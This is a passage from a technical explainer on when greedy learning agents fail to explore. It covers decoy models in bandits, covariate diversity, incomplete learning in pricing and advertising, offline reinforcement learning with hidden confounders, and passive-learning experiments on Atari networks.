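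This argument gives a lower bound on p of e<sup>−O(K/Γ²)</sup>, with Γ now measured from the decoy instead of the truth. In the table, K/Γ² is 3/0.2² = 75. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be about 3 × 10⁻³³, although the real probability is at least 38%. The bound is this low because the proof assumes much more bad luck than it takes for the agent to get stuck. The real probability can also be small. With 100 starting samples of A, the chance that their average falls below 0.5 is only about 0.1%. Regret still grows in proportion to time, but over a few thousand rounds such a rare failure may add less regret on average than exploring would.

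### Which problems have decoys?

Many standard problems have decoys, which are wrong models whose best-looking action gives the average benefit they predict. Suppose an agent chooses a dose a between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, and the average benefit is 0.8 − (a − 0.5)², which is highest at a dose of 0.5. The agent knows the shape of the curve but not where its peak is or how high it is. The curve 0.79 − (a − 0.4)² is a decoy because it peaks at a dose of 0.4 with a benefit of 0.79, which is what that dose really gives. The curve 0.71 − (a − 0.2)² is also a decoy and can keep the agent at a dose of 0.2. The agent loses an average benefit of 0.01 per round with the first decoy and 0.09 with the second.

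Slivkins and colleagues prove that decoys exist for almost all instances of this quadratic problem. They prove the same for polynomial curves of higher degree, for rewards that are linear in an arm's features, and for *Lipschitz* problems, in which the agent knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. They divide the possible values into small steps to keep the list of candidates finite. A second theorem covers infinite lists when the number of arms is finite, but leaves some borderline problems unresolved. On a continuous scale, the dose would also shift slightly with each new estimate, but this variation can fade before the agent finds the peak.

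The result also covers reinforcement learning in episodes, where an agent makes a series of decisions and then starts again. A policy replaces the arm, and the full record of states and rewards from an episode replaces the single reward. The greedy agent picks the candidate model under which its records are most probable and follows the best policy under that model. For a driver who chooses a turn at each of several junctions, a decoy is a road map that is right about every road on her usual route but shows the faster roads elsewhere as slow. The map has to match everything she observes on her route, including the time at each junction, so extra observations can eliminate decoys. If a decoy remains, she can get stuck even after several trips on every route.

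This version of the theorem assumes that the probabilities any two candidates give to the same outcome differ by at most a fixed factor, so no single observation can rule out a candidate completely.

The greedy agent's successes in this setting owe little to its greedy rule. Slivkins and colleagues show that in a self-identifiable problem, regret grows more slowly than time for any method that stops pulling an arm once the data have established the arm's average reward and shown that it isn't the best.

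### When varied situations do the exploring

Greedy agents do better when the best action changes from case to case. In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees some features of the situation, called the context, before each choice. A doctor, for example, knows something about each patient before choosing a treatment.

Suppose each patient has a score x of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and treatment i improves the patient's health by β<sub>i</sub>x on average. The true values are β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1, but a greedy doctor starts with estimates of 0 and 1. Treatment 2 then looks better for patients with x = +1, and treatment 1 looks better for patients with x = −1. The doctor gives treatment 1 to the patients with x = −1, sees an average change of −2, and corrects the estimate of β₁ to 2. As long as the two estimates differ, each treatment looks better for half of the patients, so the doctor keeps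 using both without meaning to explore.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call the general condition *covariate diversity*. Let X be the context written as a list of numbers, and let u be the difference between the agent's estimates for two arms, so that the first arm looks at least as good whenever X<sup>T</sup>u ≥ 0. The condition requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every possible u,

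λ<sub>min</sub>( E[ XX<sup>T</sup> · 1{X<sup>T</sup>u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

The indicator 1{…} keeps only the contexts in which the first arm looks at least as good. The smallest eigenvalue, λ<sub>min</sub>, measures how much those contexts vary in the direction where they vary least. If this eigenvalue is above zero for every u, each arm gets enough varied cases to correct the estimates, even when they are wrong. In the example with two treatments, λ₀ is 1/2.

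Bastani and colleagues prove that with two arms, linear rewards and covariate diversity, the greedy agent's regret grows no faster than log T, the best rate any method can achieve. They also assume that contexts where the arms are nearly equal are not too common.

Covariate diversity does not hold in many ordinary problems. If treatment i improves health by α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>i</sub>x, where x describes the patient, one treatment can look better for everyone, and the doctor may then never use the other again. Adding a constant α<sub>i</sub> to each arm's reward always breaks the condition. Without covariate diversity, or with more than two arms, the greedy agent still succeeds with some probability. The proven lower bound on this probability rises with more starting samples and larger gaps between arms, and falls with more noise and more arms.

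The doctor in the example never gives both treatments to patients with the same score, so the treatments can be compared only by assuming that a treatment's effect at x = −1 indicates its effect at x = +1. Without such an assumption, variety among patients may not help. Slivkins and colleagues find that almost all Lipschitz problems still have decoys when contexts are added, because results in one situation provide little information about distant ones.

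### How little variation is enough?

*Smoothed analysis* is the study of how a method performs when small random changes disturb a problem that may otherwise be as difficult as possible. Kannan and colleagues applied it to greedy agents in 2018. They let an adversary choose the contexts, added random noise to them, and proved that the agents' regret grows no faster than about √T.

*Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) compares the greedy agent with every other method on the same problem. Each action has its own list of features, and a single set of unknown weights θ converts any action's features into its average reward. A website might use such a model to predict clicks on news articles. The agent can choose the same article every time and still learn about the others, because the same weights apply to all of them. The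 features also vary slightly and randomly from round to round, with standard deviation ρ. This variation has a similar effect to the small probe in the reactor example, except that it comes from the environment.

The greedy agent updates its estimates after each batch of Y rounds. If another method has an average regret of R(T) after T rounds, the greedy agent's is at most about

Y × R(T/Y).

The average is over the agent's prior beliefs about θ. The batch size Y must be at least 1/ρ² times a factor that grows slowly with T and the number of features, so halving the jitter ρ quadruples the required batch size.

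The proof shows that the data a greedy agent collects can be used to simulate the data of any other method. Suppose the other method would have chosen an action with features x, halfway between two feature lists x₁ and x₂ that the greedy agent has tried. The average of the two observed rewards has the right mean, θ<sup>T</sup>x. If each reward has a noise variance of 1, this average has a variance of 1/2, and adding fresh noise of variance 1/2 makes it statistically identical to a real reward at x. With enough jitter, one batch contains enough data to simulate a reward at any x of ordinary size. After t rounds, the greedy agent therefore has at least as much information as the other method would have after t/Y rounds.

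Raghavan and colleagues show that if the jitter is independent across actions, the greedy method's regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T<sup>1/3</sup>, even in the worst case. If all actions receive the same jitter, no method can do better than about √T on some problems. Ignoring other factors, the two rates are 100 and 1,000 at a million rounds.

### Starting greedy and checking the data

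An agent often can't tell in advance whether its situations will vary enough. The Greedy-First algorithm of Bastani and colleagues starts greedy and checks the variation as it goes. For each arm, it adds up XX<sup>T</sup> over the rounds in which it chose that arm, where X is the vector describing the situation, and computes the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. If this eigenvalue is below λ₀t/4 for any arm in any round t after the first t₀, the algorithm switches permanently to a method with forced exploration.

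In the example with patients scored +1 or −1, the number is how many patients have received a treatment, and the threshold is t/8. After 800 patients, the algorithm would switch if either treatment had gone to fewer than 100 of them. If λ₀ is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it from the first t₀ rounds.

The test checks whether the data would be enough to detect a mistake, not whether the agent has made one. An arm that is worse for everyone will therefore also trigger the switch, because a greedy agent stops choosing it. The benefit is that regret grows no faster than log T, whether or not covariate diversity holds.

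Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 problems with two arms, three features and 10,000 rounds. With varied contexts, the greedy agent had the lowest regret of the methods compared, and Greedy-First matched it without ever switching to exploration. They then added a constant term, which breaks covariate diversity. The greedy agent's average regret grew in proportion to time, and Greedy-First did best. It switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs, or in 139 when they drew the arms' parameters from a different distribution. Greedy choices were good enough in most runs, but regret in the others was large enough to drive up the average.

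Results on real data were also mixed. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of them. When Bastani and colleagues ran their own tests on four medical datasets, the greedy agent and Greedy-First did best on two, but the greedy agent got stuck on a third, which contained fetal heart rate recordings.

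The fourth dataset concerned doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The greedy agent had the lowest regret, yet it never gave a patient the high dose. Few patients needed that dose, and regret counted every wrong dose equally, so ignoring those patients added less regret over the length of the dataset than learning to recognise them would have. Greedy-First detected that the high dose lacked data, began to explore, and had higher regret. Bastani and colleagues expect Greedy-First to do better than the greedy agent with more patients, and the greedy agent to do badly if mistakes count for more in patients who need the high dose.

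## Do the small changes of action that come with learning suffice?

A greedy agent that sets a price or a dose on a continuous scale seldom repeats an action exactly, because each result shifts its estimates a little. Two doses were enough to give the answer in the fertiliser example, so the agent might eventually learn what its actions do from these small changes, without exploring.

Often it doesn't, because its actions settle down too quickly. Economists call this failure *incomplete learning*. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove that it happens under almost any rule that responds smoothly to beliefs. Their agent chooses an action x in each period and observes

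y = α + βx + ε,

where α and β are fixed but unknown and ε is fresh noise, normally distributed with variance 1. The agent knows that the relationship is a straight line, starts with a normal (bell-shaped) prior that rules out no values of α and β, and updates it by Bayes' rule. No hidden cause links its actions to the noise.

One of their examples is a firm that chooses how much to advertise. Sales are y, and advertising at level x costs x²/2, so average profit is α + βx − x²/2, which is highest at x = β. The greedy firm therefore sets x equal to b, its current estimate of β.

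### How much does a change of action teach?

Let V be the *precision* of the firm's belief about the slope β, meaning 1 divided by the variance. A precision of 25 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2. Let D be the gap between the firm's new action and the average of its past actions. Each period changes the precision by this rule:

new V = old V + κD².

The factor κ is A/(A + 1), where A is the number of past observations plus a weight for the prior, so κ is close to 1 after the first few periods. A gap of 1 raises the precision V from 25 to about 26, while a gap of 0.1 raises it only to about 25.01. To halve the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1, the firm needs a precision of 100. That takes about 75 periods with a gap of 1, or 7,500 periods with a gap of 0.1.

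For the firm to learn β exactly, V must grow without limit, which requires the squared gaps to have an infinite sum. An action can keep changing forever without meeting this requirement. If the gaps are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, their squares add up to only 4/3.

### Why the gaps shrink

Suppose sales differ from the firm's prediction by ε. The firm has to decide how much of the surprise to put down to its baseline sales α and how much to the effect of advertising β. If its action was close to the past average, the surprise tells it little about β, and its estimate b changes by only about (D/V) × ε. Since the firm sets x = b, its next action changes by the same small amount. After many periods the average of past actions hardly moves, so the next gap is about

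next D ≈ (1 + ε/V) × D.

The firm thus multiplies its gap by a random factor in every period. The factor is 1 on average, but repeated multiplication still tends to shrink the gap. For example, if V stays at 4 and ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the factor is 1.25 or 0.75. One period with each factor leaves 1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94 of the gap. After 100 periods, 50 with each factor, about 4% is left.

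This shrinkage weakens as the firm learns. At V = 40, one positive and one negative surprise together leave 99.94% of the gap. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gaps still shrink fast enough for V to stay finite. A proof was needed because, if the gaps stayed large for long enough, V could in principle grow so fast that they never shrank much.

### Which rules have this problem?

The proof needs two conditions, one of which is smoothness. The firm's rule makes the action a function of its estimates a and b of α and β, and of the matrix Σ that describes its uncertainty about them. Near Σ = 0, where the firm is almost certain, this function must have derivatives that don't change too abruptly (they must be locally Lipschitz). A small revision of beliefs then produces a small change of action.

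The other condition, *transversality*, concerns revisions that the firm's data cannot check. As in the fertiliser example, the firm can raise its estimate of the slope and lower its estimate of the intercept by x times as much without changing its prediction at x. Transversality requires the firm to change its action after such a revision. Write h(a,b) for the action it would choose if it were certain of a and b, and h<sub>a</sub> and h<sub>b</sub> for the rates at which h changes with a and with b. The condition is

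h<sub>b</sub> ≠ h × h<sub>a</sub>

at the true values. For the advertising firm, h = b, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. A seller who picks the price x that maximises revenue, x(a + bx), has h = −a/(2b). The two sides then differ by a/(4b²), which is zero only if a is zero.

Responding to beliefs hinders learning because the noise multiplies the gap by a random factor only if the firm acts on its revised slope. But a rule that ignores beliefs altogether also fails, because its action never varies.

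Under these conditions, for almost every true pair (α, β), the precision V stays finite and the slope estimate settles on an incorrect value with probability one. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero area in the plane of possible pairs. The action also settles, and the agent correctly predicts that action's average outcome. The theorem covers rules of thumb, such as spending a fixed amount plus a multiple of the estimated return, and automated systems that maximise each period's payoff.

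### How wrong does the agent end up?

"Incorrect" here means not exactly true. When learning stops at a precision V, the agent's belief about β still has a standard deviation of 1/√V. For the advertising firm, an error of e in the slope costs e²/2 a period. A typical error is about 0.1 at a precision of 100, which costs 0.005 a period, and about 1 at a precision of 1, which costs 0.5. The theorem puts no upper limit on the precision an agent reaches before it stops learning, so a firm that varied its advertising widely in its early years may end up so close to the truth that the error hardly matters.

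Larger errors can last too. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm believes that its baseline sales are 26 and that each unit of advertising adds 8. It advertises at x = 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so the firm sees no sign of its error. It earns 58 a period, though it would earn 60 at x = 10.

A belief of this kind is called a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a term Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. The agent takes the action that is best under its belief, and that action produces the average outcome the agent expected. The truth usually meets this definition, but so does every other point on the curve a = α + βb − b² with b inside the firm's allowed range. Each wrong point acts like a decoy in a structured bandit. Kaji and colleagues prove that if a firm's prior is concentrated closely enough around such a point, the probability that the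 firm stays close to it can be arbitrarily near 1. This holds even though the prior gives some probability to the truth and the firm revises both estimates after every result.

Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 greedy advertisers for 5,000 periods, with α = β = 10 and advertising limited to between 0 and 20. By the end, the firms' slope estimates had almost stopped changing. 56% of the firms overestimated their baseline sales and underestimated the effect of advertising, which the researchers call overconfidence. The other 44% made the opposite mistake. All the firms had started with the same prior, centred on the true values, so only random noise determined which mistake each one made. These percentages don't show how large the errors were.

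### Does it help to plan ahead?

A greedy firm ignores the value of information for later decisions. A planner would consider that value and might give up some profit now to learn more about β. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild used a pricing model to show that even the best possible plan can leave a seller ignorant of the truth. His seller could choose only from a finite set of prices, but *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) credits McLennan with showing that the same can happen when the seller may charge any price in a range.

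The reason is that planners usually discount the future, by a factor γ below 1 for each period of delay. A rough calculation for the advertising firm gives the point at which experiments stop paying. With precision V, the firm expects to lose 1/(2V) a period because it doesn't know β exactly. Suppose its past actions average close to its best-looking action, and it now moves a distance d away for one period. The move costs d²/2 and raises V by about d², which lowers the expected loss in each later period by about d²/(2V²). Discounted and added up, those savings are worth γ/(1 − γ) times that amount. They exceed the cost only while

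V < √(γ/(1 − γ)).

For γ = 0.99, the limit is a precision of about 10, or a standard deviation of 0.32 in the firm's belief about β. For γ = 0.9999, it is 100, or a standard deviation of 0.1. A more patient planner experiments for longer, but it still reaches a point where learning more isn't worthwhile.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves the general result. The proof has to allow for optimal plans that are not smooth, since a plan can jump between actions or choose at random between two equally good ones. It shows that once beliefs are concentrated, every optimal action is close to what some smooth rule would choose. The distance is at most a constant times the square of the sum of the current gap and the remaining uncertainty about the average outcome. If that sum is 0.1, the distance is at most 0.01 times the constant,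 which is too small to keep the gaps from shrinking.

As a result, for every γ below 1 and almost every true α and β, the advertising planner ends with an incorrect slope with probability one. The same holds for their models of a seller and a central bank. The planner can work this out before it starts but follows the plan anyway, because finding the exact slope would cost more than the knowledge is worth.

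Kaji and colleagues simulated such planners with γ = 0.6 and true values α = β = 1, running 256 firms for 1,000 periods from each starting belief. Firms that began with a slope estimate of 0.5 ended at a median of 0.53, and those that began at 1.5 ended at a median of 1.36. From another starting belief, some firms settled near a wrong slope while others kept learning. These planners care very little about the future, since a payoff ten periods ahead counts for only 0.6% of its value. The firms that started at 0.5 and 1.5 also began with a precision of 4, already above the limit of about 1.2 that the rough calculation gives for γ = 0.6. The simulation therefore gives little evidence of how far from the truth a patient planner would end up.

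A plan that is best on average may also not suit the person who follows it. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* points out that a seller may face only one market, and may care more about revenue in that market than about the average over all the markets it might have faced.

### Why do the guarantees for Thompson sampling still hold?

Researchers have proved that, in many bandit problems, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This seems to conflict with a theorem that the best plan never finds the truth.

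The two results use different standards. Kaji and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than time if and only if an agent achieves the best possible long-run average reward. This is also the goal of an infinitely patient agent (one for which γ approaches 1). Reward lost to early experiments doesn't matter to such an agent, because a total loss that grows more slowly than time doesn't affect the long-run average.

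For an agent with γ = 0.99, by contrast, payoffs after the first 1,000 periods make up only 0.004% of the total weight, so early losses matter and very late mistakes hardly do. Kaji and colleagues show that a method with a positive probability of finding the exact truth, at the ordinary parameter values their theorem covers, is not optimal for any γ below 1, but they don't show that it is much worse than the optimal plan. A designer who wants an agent to perform well over a long period of unknown length has good reason to prefer the long-run standard.

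### Rules that hold an outcome at a target

Some agents want a particular outcome rather than the highest one. A doctor may adjust a dose to keep a patient's blood pressure at a target y*. The greedy rule then chooses the dose x that solves a + bx = y*, so h = (y* − a)/b. For this rule h<sub>b</sub> equals h × h<sub>a</sub>, so transversality fails. If the doctor revises the slope and intercept without changing the predicted outcome at the current dose x, that dose still appears to hit the target, so the doctor keeps it.

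Greedy agents can learn under this rule. The doctor adjusts the dose to correct errors in the predicted average outcome, and after t periods these errors are typically about 1/√t in size. The sum of their squares grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which increases without limit but reaches only about 10 after 10,000 periods. In an example by Kaji and colleagues, the target is 0 and the prior is centred on an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, each with a small variance s. The agent finds the exact truth with probability at least 1 − 32s, which is about 97% for s = 0.001.

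Wrong beliefs also do less harm here. If an agent expects an action to hit the target, and its prediction for that action is correct, the action hits it. den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, use this to explain why pricing is harder. A seller who has settled on a wrong demand curve predicts sales correctly at the current price, but that price isn't the best one.

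The exception can fail when the allowed actions are limited. In 1982, Lai and Robbins studied the target problem with doses in mind. Their agent fits a straight line to its data by least squares, and its dose must stay between a minimum and a maximum. They proved that, for some true values of the line's parameters, there is a positive probability that the dose settles at the wrong level. An unlucky start can push the agent to one of the limits, where every further result comes from the same dose. They also gave a modified rule that learns the truth, with regret that grows only like log T.

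### When two demand curves cross

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study incomplete learning in a setting simple enough to calculate how often it happens. A seller offers a product to one customer after another and can set any price p from 0.5 to 1.5. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is true.

| Demand curve | Probability of a sale at price p | Best price | Probability of a sale at p = 1 |
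|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1.4 − 0.9p | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0.8 − 0.3p | 1.33 | 0.5 |

At a price of 1, a sale is equally likely under both curves, so the seller learns nothing from either a sale or a refusal. A greedy seller charges this price when it gives the flat curve a probability of 2/3. As its belief approaches 2/3, its price approaches 1, it learns less from each customer, and its belief moves in smaller steps. Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief can never jump past 2/3.

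Suppose the seller starts out believing the two curves are equally likely. If the flat curve is true, the seller's belief in it should rise towards certainty, but it always gets stuck at 2/3. If the steep curve is true, the belief gets stuck there with probability one half, according to their formula. Overall, the seller ends up charging a price of 1 in three cases out of four, which loses about 6% of the best possible revenue if demand is flat and 8% if it is steep.

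A second example shows why smoothness matters. Harrison and colleagues replace the straight lines with two S-shaped curves that cross at a price of 0.95. The greedy price then jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 when the probability the seller assigns to one curve passes 0.54. The seller never charges a price close to 0.95, so every customer provides some information, and the seller quickly identifies the true curve without trying to.

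With the straight lines, the seller can avoid getting stuck by never charging a price within 0.2 of 1. In simulations, the total loss from not knowing the demand curve then levelled off at the profit an informed seller would expect from about 7 customers. Staying only 0.05 away also worked, but the loss rose to the profit from close to 40 customers. The seller can instead charge a test price whenever its belief comes within 0.3 of the point where it would get stuck. Over 2,000 customers, the loss was equal to the profit from about 4 customers with a test price of 0.5, but from 144 with a test price of 1, because sales at that price don't show which curve is right.

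### Forcing prices apart

Sellers usually face more than two possible demand curves, and no single price is uninformative for all of them. Den Boer and Zwart let demand depend on two unknown numbers, as in the model of Kaji and colleagues. They prove that with linear demand and normal noise, the greedy price has a positive probability of failing to reach the best price. In their proof, the seller gets stuck at the highest allowed price. They note that a manager could respond by raising the limit, but their simulations suggest that prices also settle at wrong values inside the range. In 2026, Kaji and colleagues proved this pattern for sellers who learn by Bayes' rule.

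den Boer and Zwart's remedy is a *taboo interval* around the average of all past prices. The seller charges the greedy price unless it falls inside the interval, and otherwise charges the best-looking price outside it. The interval narrows over time, slowly enough that the squared deviations of the prices from their average keep adding up without limit.

A short calculation, ignoring constant factors, gives the right amount of variation. Let J be the sum of these squared deviations. The seller's error about the best price is then about 1/√J. Because revenue is flat near its peak, the loss from this error is about its square, which is 1/J a period, or T/J over T periods. The deviations cost about J. Over 10,000 periods, the total loss is 1,010 when J is 10 or 1,000, but 200 when J is 100. The total is lowest when J = √T, and this minimum grows in proportion to √T. A greedy seller whose J stops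 growing loses an amount proportional to T.

Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, prove that no pricing method can do better than this rate in the worst case, and that many methods come close to it, with regret of at most about √T × log T. A method has to make J grow at least in proportion to √t and keep the sum of its squared departures from the greedy price within a multiple of √t. One such method keeps the price in period t at least κt<sup>−1/4</sup> away from the average of past prices. With κ = 1, the minimum distance is 0.5 in period 16 and 0.1 in period 10,000. Charging a fixed test price in every tenth period would also reveal the demand curve, but the seller would continue to lose revenue on the tests at the same rate, so its regret would grow in proportion to time.

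Random variation can also let an agent learn what its actions do. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) simulates a trader in demand response, reductions in customers' electricity use. When the trader set prices greedily, the price soon settled at a wrong value and regret grew in proportion to time. When the trader added random perturbations to the price, its estimates converged to the true values.

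An agent may also benefit from variation that it doesn't create. Kaji and colleagues prove their theorems for agents that learn only from the outcomes of their own chosen actions, in a world that doesn't change. They note that outside data, competitors' actions, natural variation or mandated experiments could change the conclusion. For example, if a regulator required the advertising firm to move one unit away from its past average in every hundredth period, the firm's precision would rise by about 1 every hundred periods, without limit.

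Outside knowledge can also reduce the regret that comes with learning. Keskin and Zeevi consider a bank that has charged one interest rate for years and therefore knows the average demand at that rate. When it charges any other rate, it can compare demand at the two. If the old rate isn't the best one, the bank can keep its regret to the order of log T instead of √T, but it still has to make sure to move away from the old rate. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation, regret grew in proportion to time for a greedy seller with this knowledge, but not for a seller that forced its price away from the old one.

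## Can an agent learn its actions' effects from data another agent collected?

An agent could avoid exploring if someone else had already tried the actions and kept a record. Hospitals have records of past treatments, for example, and research groups have archives of driving video. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from fixed records like these, without taking new actions.

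A record can fall short because it contains few or no examples of the action the agent wants to know about. It can also fall short when it contains plenty of examples, if whoever chose the actions had reasons that aren't in the record, like the commuter's neighbour with his traffic report.

### Actions chosen for hidden reasons

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate hidden reasons with a physician who chooses between two treatments. Each patient has an age U, scaled so that all values from 0 to 1 are equally common. The physician gives treatment 0 to patients with U ≥ 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover if U < 0.4 on treatment 0, and if U < 0.4 − Δ on treatment 1, where Δ is a fixed number between 0 and 0.4, so treatment 0 is better. The learner sees the treatments and recoveries but not the ages, because of privacy rules.

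| | Recovery rate in the record | The same, if Δ = 0.1 | Recovery rate if everyone gets the treatment | The same, if Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 − 1.25Δ | 0.375 | 0.4 − Δ | 0.3 |

In the record, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because only the oldest patients took it and they would not have recovered on either treatment. The worse treatment therefore looks better for every allowed value of Δ.

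Without further assumptions, the learner can only bound the effect. With Δ = 0.1, 20% of patients took treatment 0 and none of them recovered. The other 80% might or might not have recovered on it, so the recovery rate if everyone took treatment 0 could be anything from 0 to 0.8. For treatment 1, 30% of all patients took it and recovered, and 20% didn't take it, so the rate if everyone took it is between 0.3 and 0.5. Treatment 0's recovery rate could be anywhere from 50 percentage points lower than treatment 1's to 50 points higher.

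Adding ages to this record would expose the hidden cause but still not show the treatment's effect. The physician never gave both treatments to patients of the same age, so the fuller record would fail the positivity condition. The physician would have to vary the treatment at random, as the commuter did with her coin.

An agent can learn what an action does by watching something else vary it. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) tested this with three signals that switch on and off. In one version, signal 1 switches on signal 2, which then switches on signal 3. In the other, signal 1 switches on both, with a longer delay for signal 3. With suitable settings, the two versions produce the same patterns, so a learner that only watches the signals can't tell them apart. A learner can distinguish them if something outside the system sometimes switches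 on a single signal and the learner sees which one, because switching on signal 2 tends to bring on signal 3 only in the first version. Lansdell's learning program solved the problem after a few thousand practice rounds, both when it chose the interventions itself and when it only observed them.

### How much of the right data does an agent need?

If the record includes everything that influenced both the actions and the outcomes, the remaining question is coverage, the degree to which the data contain the state-action pairs that the agent needs to know about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a standard measure. Let d<sub>h</sub><sup>π</sup>(s,a) be the probability that an agent with policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. If π* is the best policy and π<sub>b</sub> is the policy that collected the data, the *concentrability coefficient* is

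C* = the largest value of d<sub>h</sub><sup>π*</sup>(s,a) / d<sub>h</sub><sup>π<sub>b</sub></sup>(s,a) over all steps, states and actions.

Suppose the best route to work takes a particular turn at each of three junctions, and the recorded drivers take each of these turns 10% of the time. One recorded trip in a thousand follows the whole route. If no other route leads to the third junction, C* is 1/0.001 = 1,000. If no driver takes one of the turns, C* is infinite.

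The survey reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues for problems with a limited number of states. To find a policy within ε of the best, it is enough to have data in proportion to

|S| × H² × C* / ε²,

where |S| is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. If C* is infinite, no method can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that early analyses typically required the data to cover every state and action that any policy could reach, while later ones required it to cover only those reached by the policy the agent is trying to find. The weaker requirement is enough for the agent to learn to act well, but not to learn what every action does.

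Hidden causes can lead to wrong conclusions even when C* is low. One in five of the physician's patients took treatment 0, so C* for a policy that always prescribes it is only 5, yet the record makes the worse treatment look better. The theorem assumes that the recorded state includes every relevant variable.

Coverage may also not be enough when there are too many states to list and the agent has to generalise from those in the record. *A Tutorial* (2025) cites a result by Foster and colleagues that the agent may need an impractically large amount of data even if the data cover everything any policy can reach and the agent's family of possible value functions includes the correct one for every policy. Tkachuk and colleagues showed that a practical amount is enough if the data come from running a policy.

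### Two networks with the same experience

Agents that use neural networks have to generalise in this way. Ten years ago they were already learning to play Atari video games from the screen image, and in 2021 researchers used these games to test whether such an agent can learn from another agent's experience.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) bases its experimental design on a 1963 study of kittens. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of kittens so that both saw the same things, but only one controlled where they moved. Only the kittens in control developed adequate vision.

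In the Atari version, two networks with the same structure start with different random weights. Each estimates the value Q(s,a) of every action from the screen. The active network plays the game, mostly taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Both networks train on the same batches of the active network's experience in the same order. The passive network plays only in tests, and it does not train on data from those tests.

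Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn to play well from the same data its partner learned from successfully. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active one usually took, but less similar values to other actions. After 100 million steps of play, their highest-rated actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

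A difference in the highest-rated action doesn't always matter, because several actions may be equally good. The passive network did well in Pong, for example, which has only three actions and many states where none of them has lasting consequences.

### What causes the gap?

Ostrovski and colleagues ran further tests, mostly on four games, to find out why the passive network did worse. They first changed how often the active network acted at random. The more often it did, the closer the passive network's score came to the active network's. But random play also lowers the active network's own score, which makes this comparison harder to interpret. They therefore repeated the test with a fixed player that supplied data at different levels of randomness, and the learner again did better with more random data.

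The gap stayed about the same when the randomness came from the game itself. In one version, the game sometimes ignored the chosen action and repeated the previous one. This made the outcomes less predictable but didn't lead the active network to try actions it would otherwise have avoided.

The networks normally learn from the latest million steps. When the passive network could draw on a longer history, its performance held up for longer but still ended well below its partner's. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that a longer history also explains why an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues had better results with offline learning, since it used all 200 million steps of a training run.

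Another possible cause was the way these networks learn. After each step, the network moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards

r + γ × (its estimated value of the best action in the next state),

so an error about one state can spread to others. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the same targets as its partner. It stopped overestimating values relative to the active network, but most of the gap in scores remained.

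One test began with two identical networks that already played well. The first stopped learning but kept playing, and the second trained on the first one's games. In all but the easiest games, the second network's play soon got much worse. The same thing happened when it was trained to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, with none of its own estimates in the targets. Its prediction errors on the recorded actions became small even as its play got much worse.

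A network can have small errors on the recorded actions and still play badly, because it chooses by comparing all the actions. Suppose the active player has 18 actions and acts at random 1% of the time. Each action it doesn't favour then appears about once in 1,800 steps, so it has little influence on training. If the network's estimates for ten such actions are typically off by 0.2 in either direction, the highest of the ten will be about 0.3 too high on average. A greedy player picks that action whenever its estimate is higher than the familiar action's.

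An active agent corrects this kind of mistake by trying the overrated action, as the greedy agent does with an overrated arm. Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive network do the same by mixing some of its own games into its training data. The gap was much smaller when 10% to 20% of the data came from its own games, and it disappeared when half did.

Passive learning is still possible in principle. Because the active network sometimes acts at random, every action has some chance of appearing in each state it visits, so an agent that kept a separate estimate for every state and action could get them all right with enough data. The passive networks fail because they generalise wrongly from common actions to rare ones. Consistent with this, the passive network did as well as its partner when it shared all but the last of its partner's layers, which left it much less room to generalise differently.

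### Does a model of the environment help?

An agent might do better if it learned a *world model*, a model of its environment that predicts what will follow an action, instead of learning the value of each action directly. Since the laws of motion are the same for every agent, one agent's data might seem good enough to train another's world model.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, which trains its policy on sequences generated by its world model. On 31 tasks, including robot movement and simple games, the agents that learned from another agent's data generally did worse than the agent that collected it.

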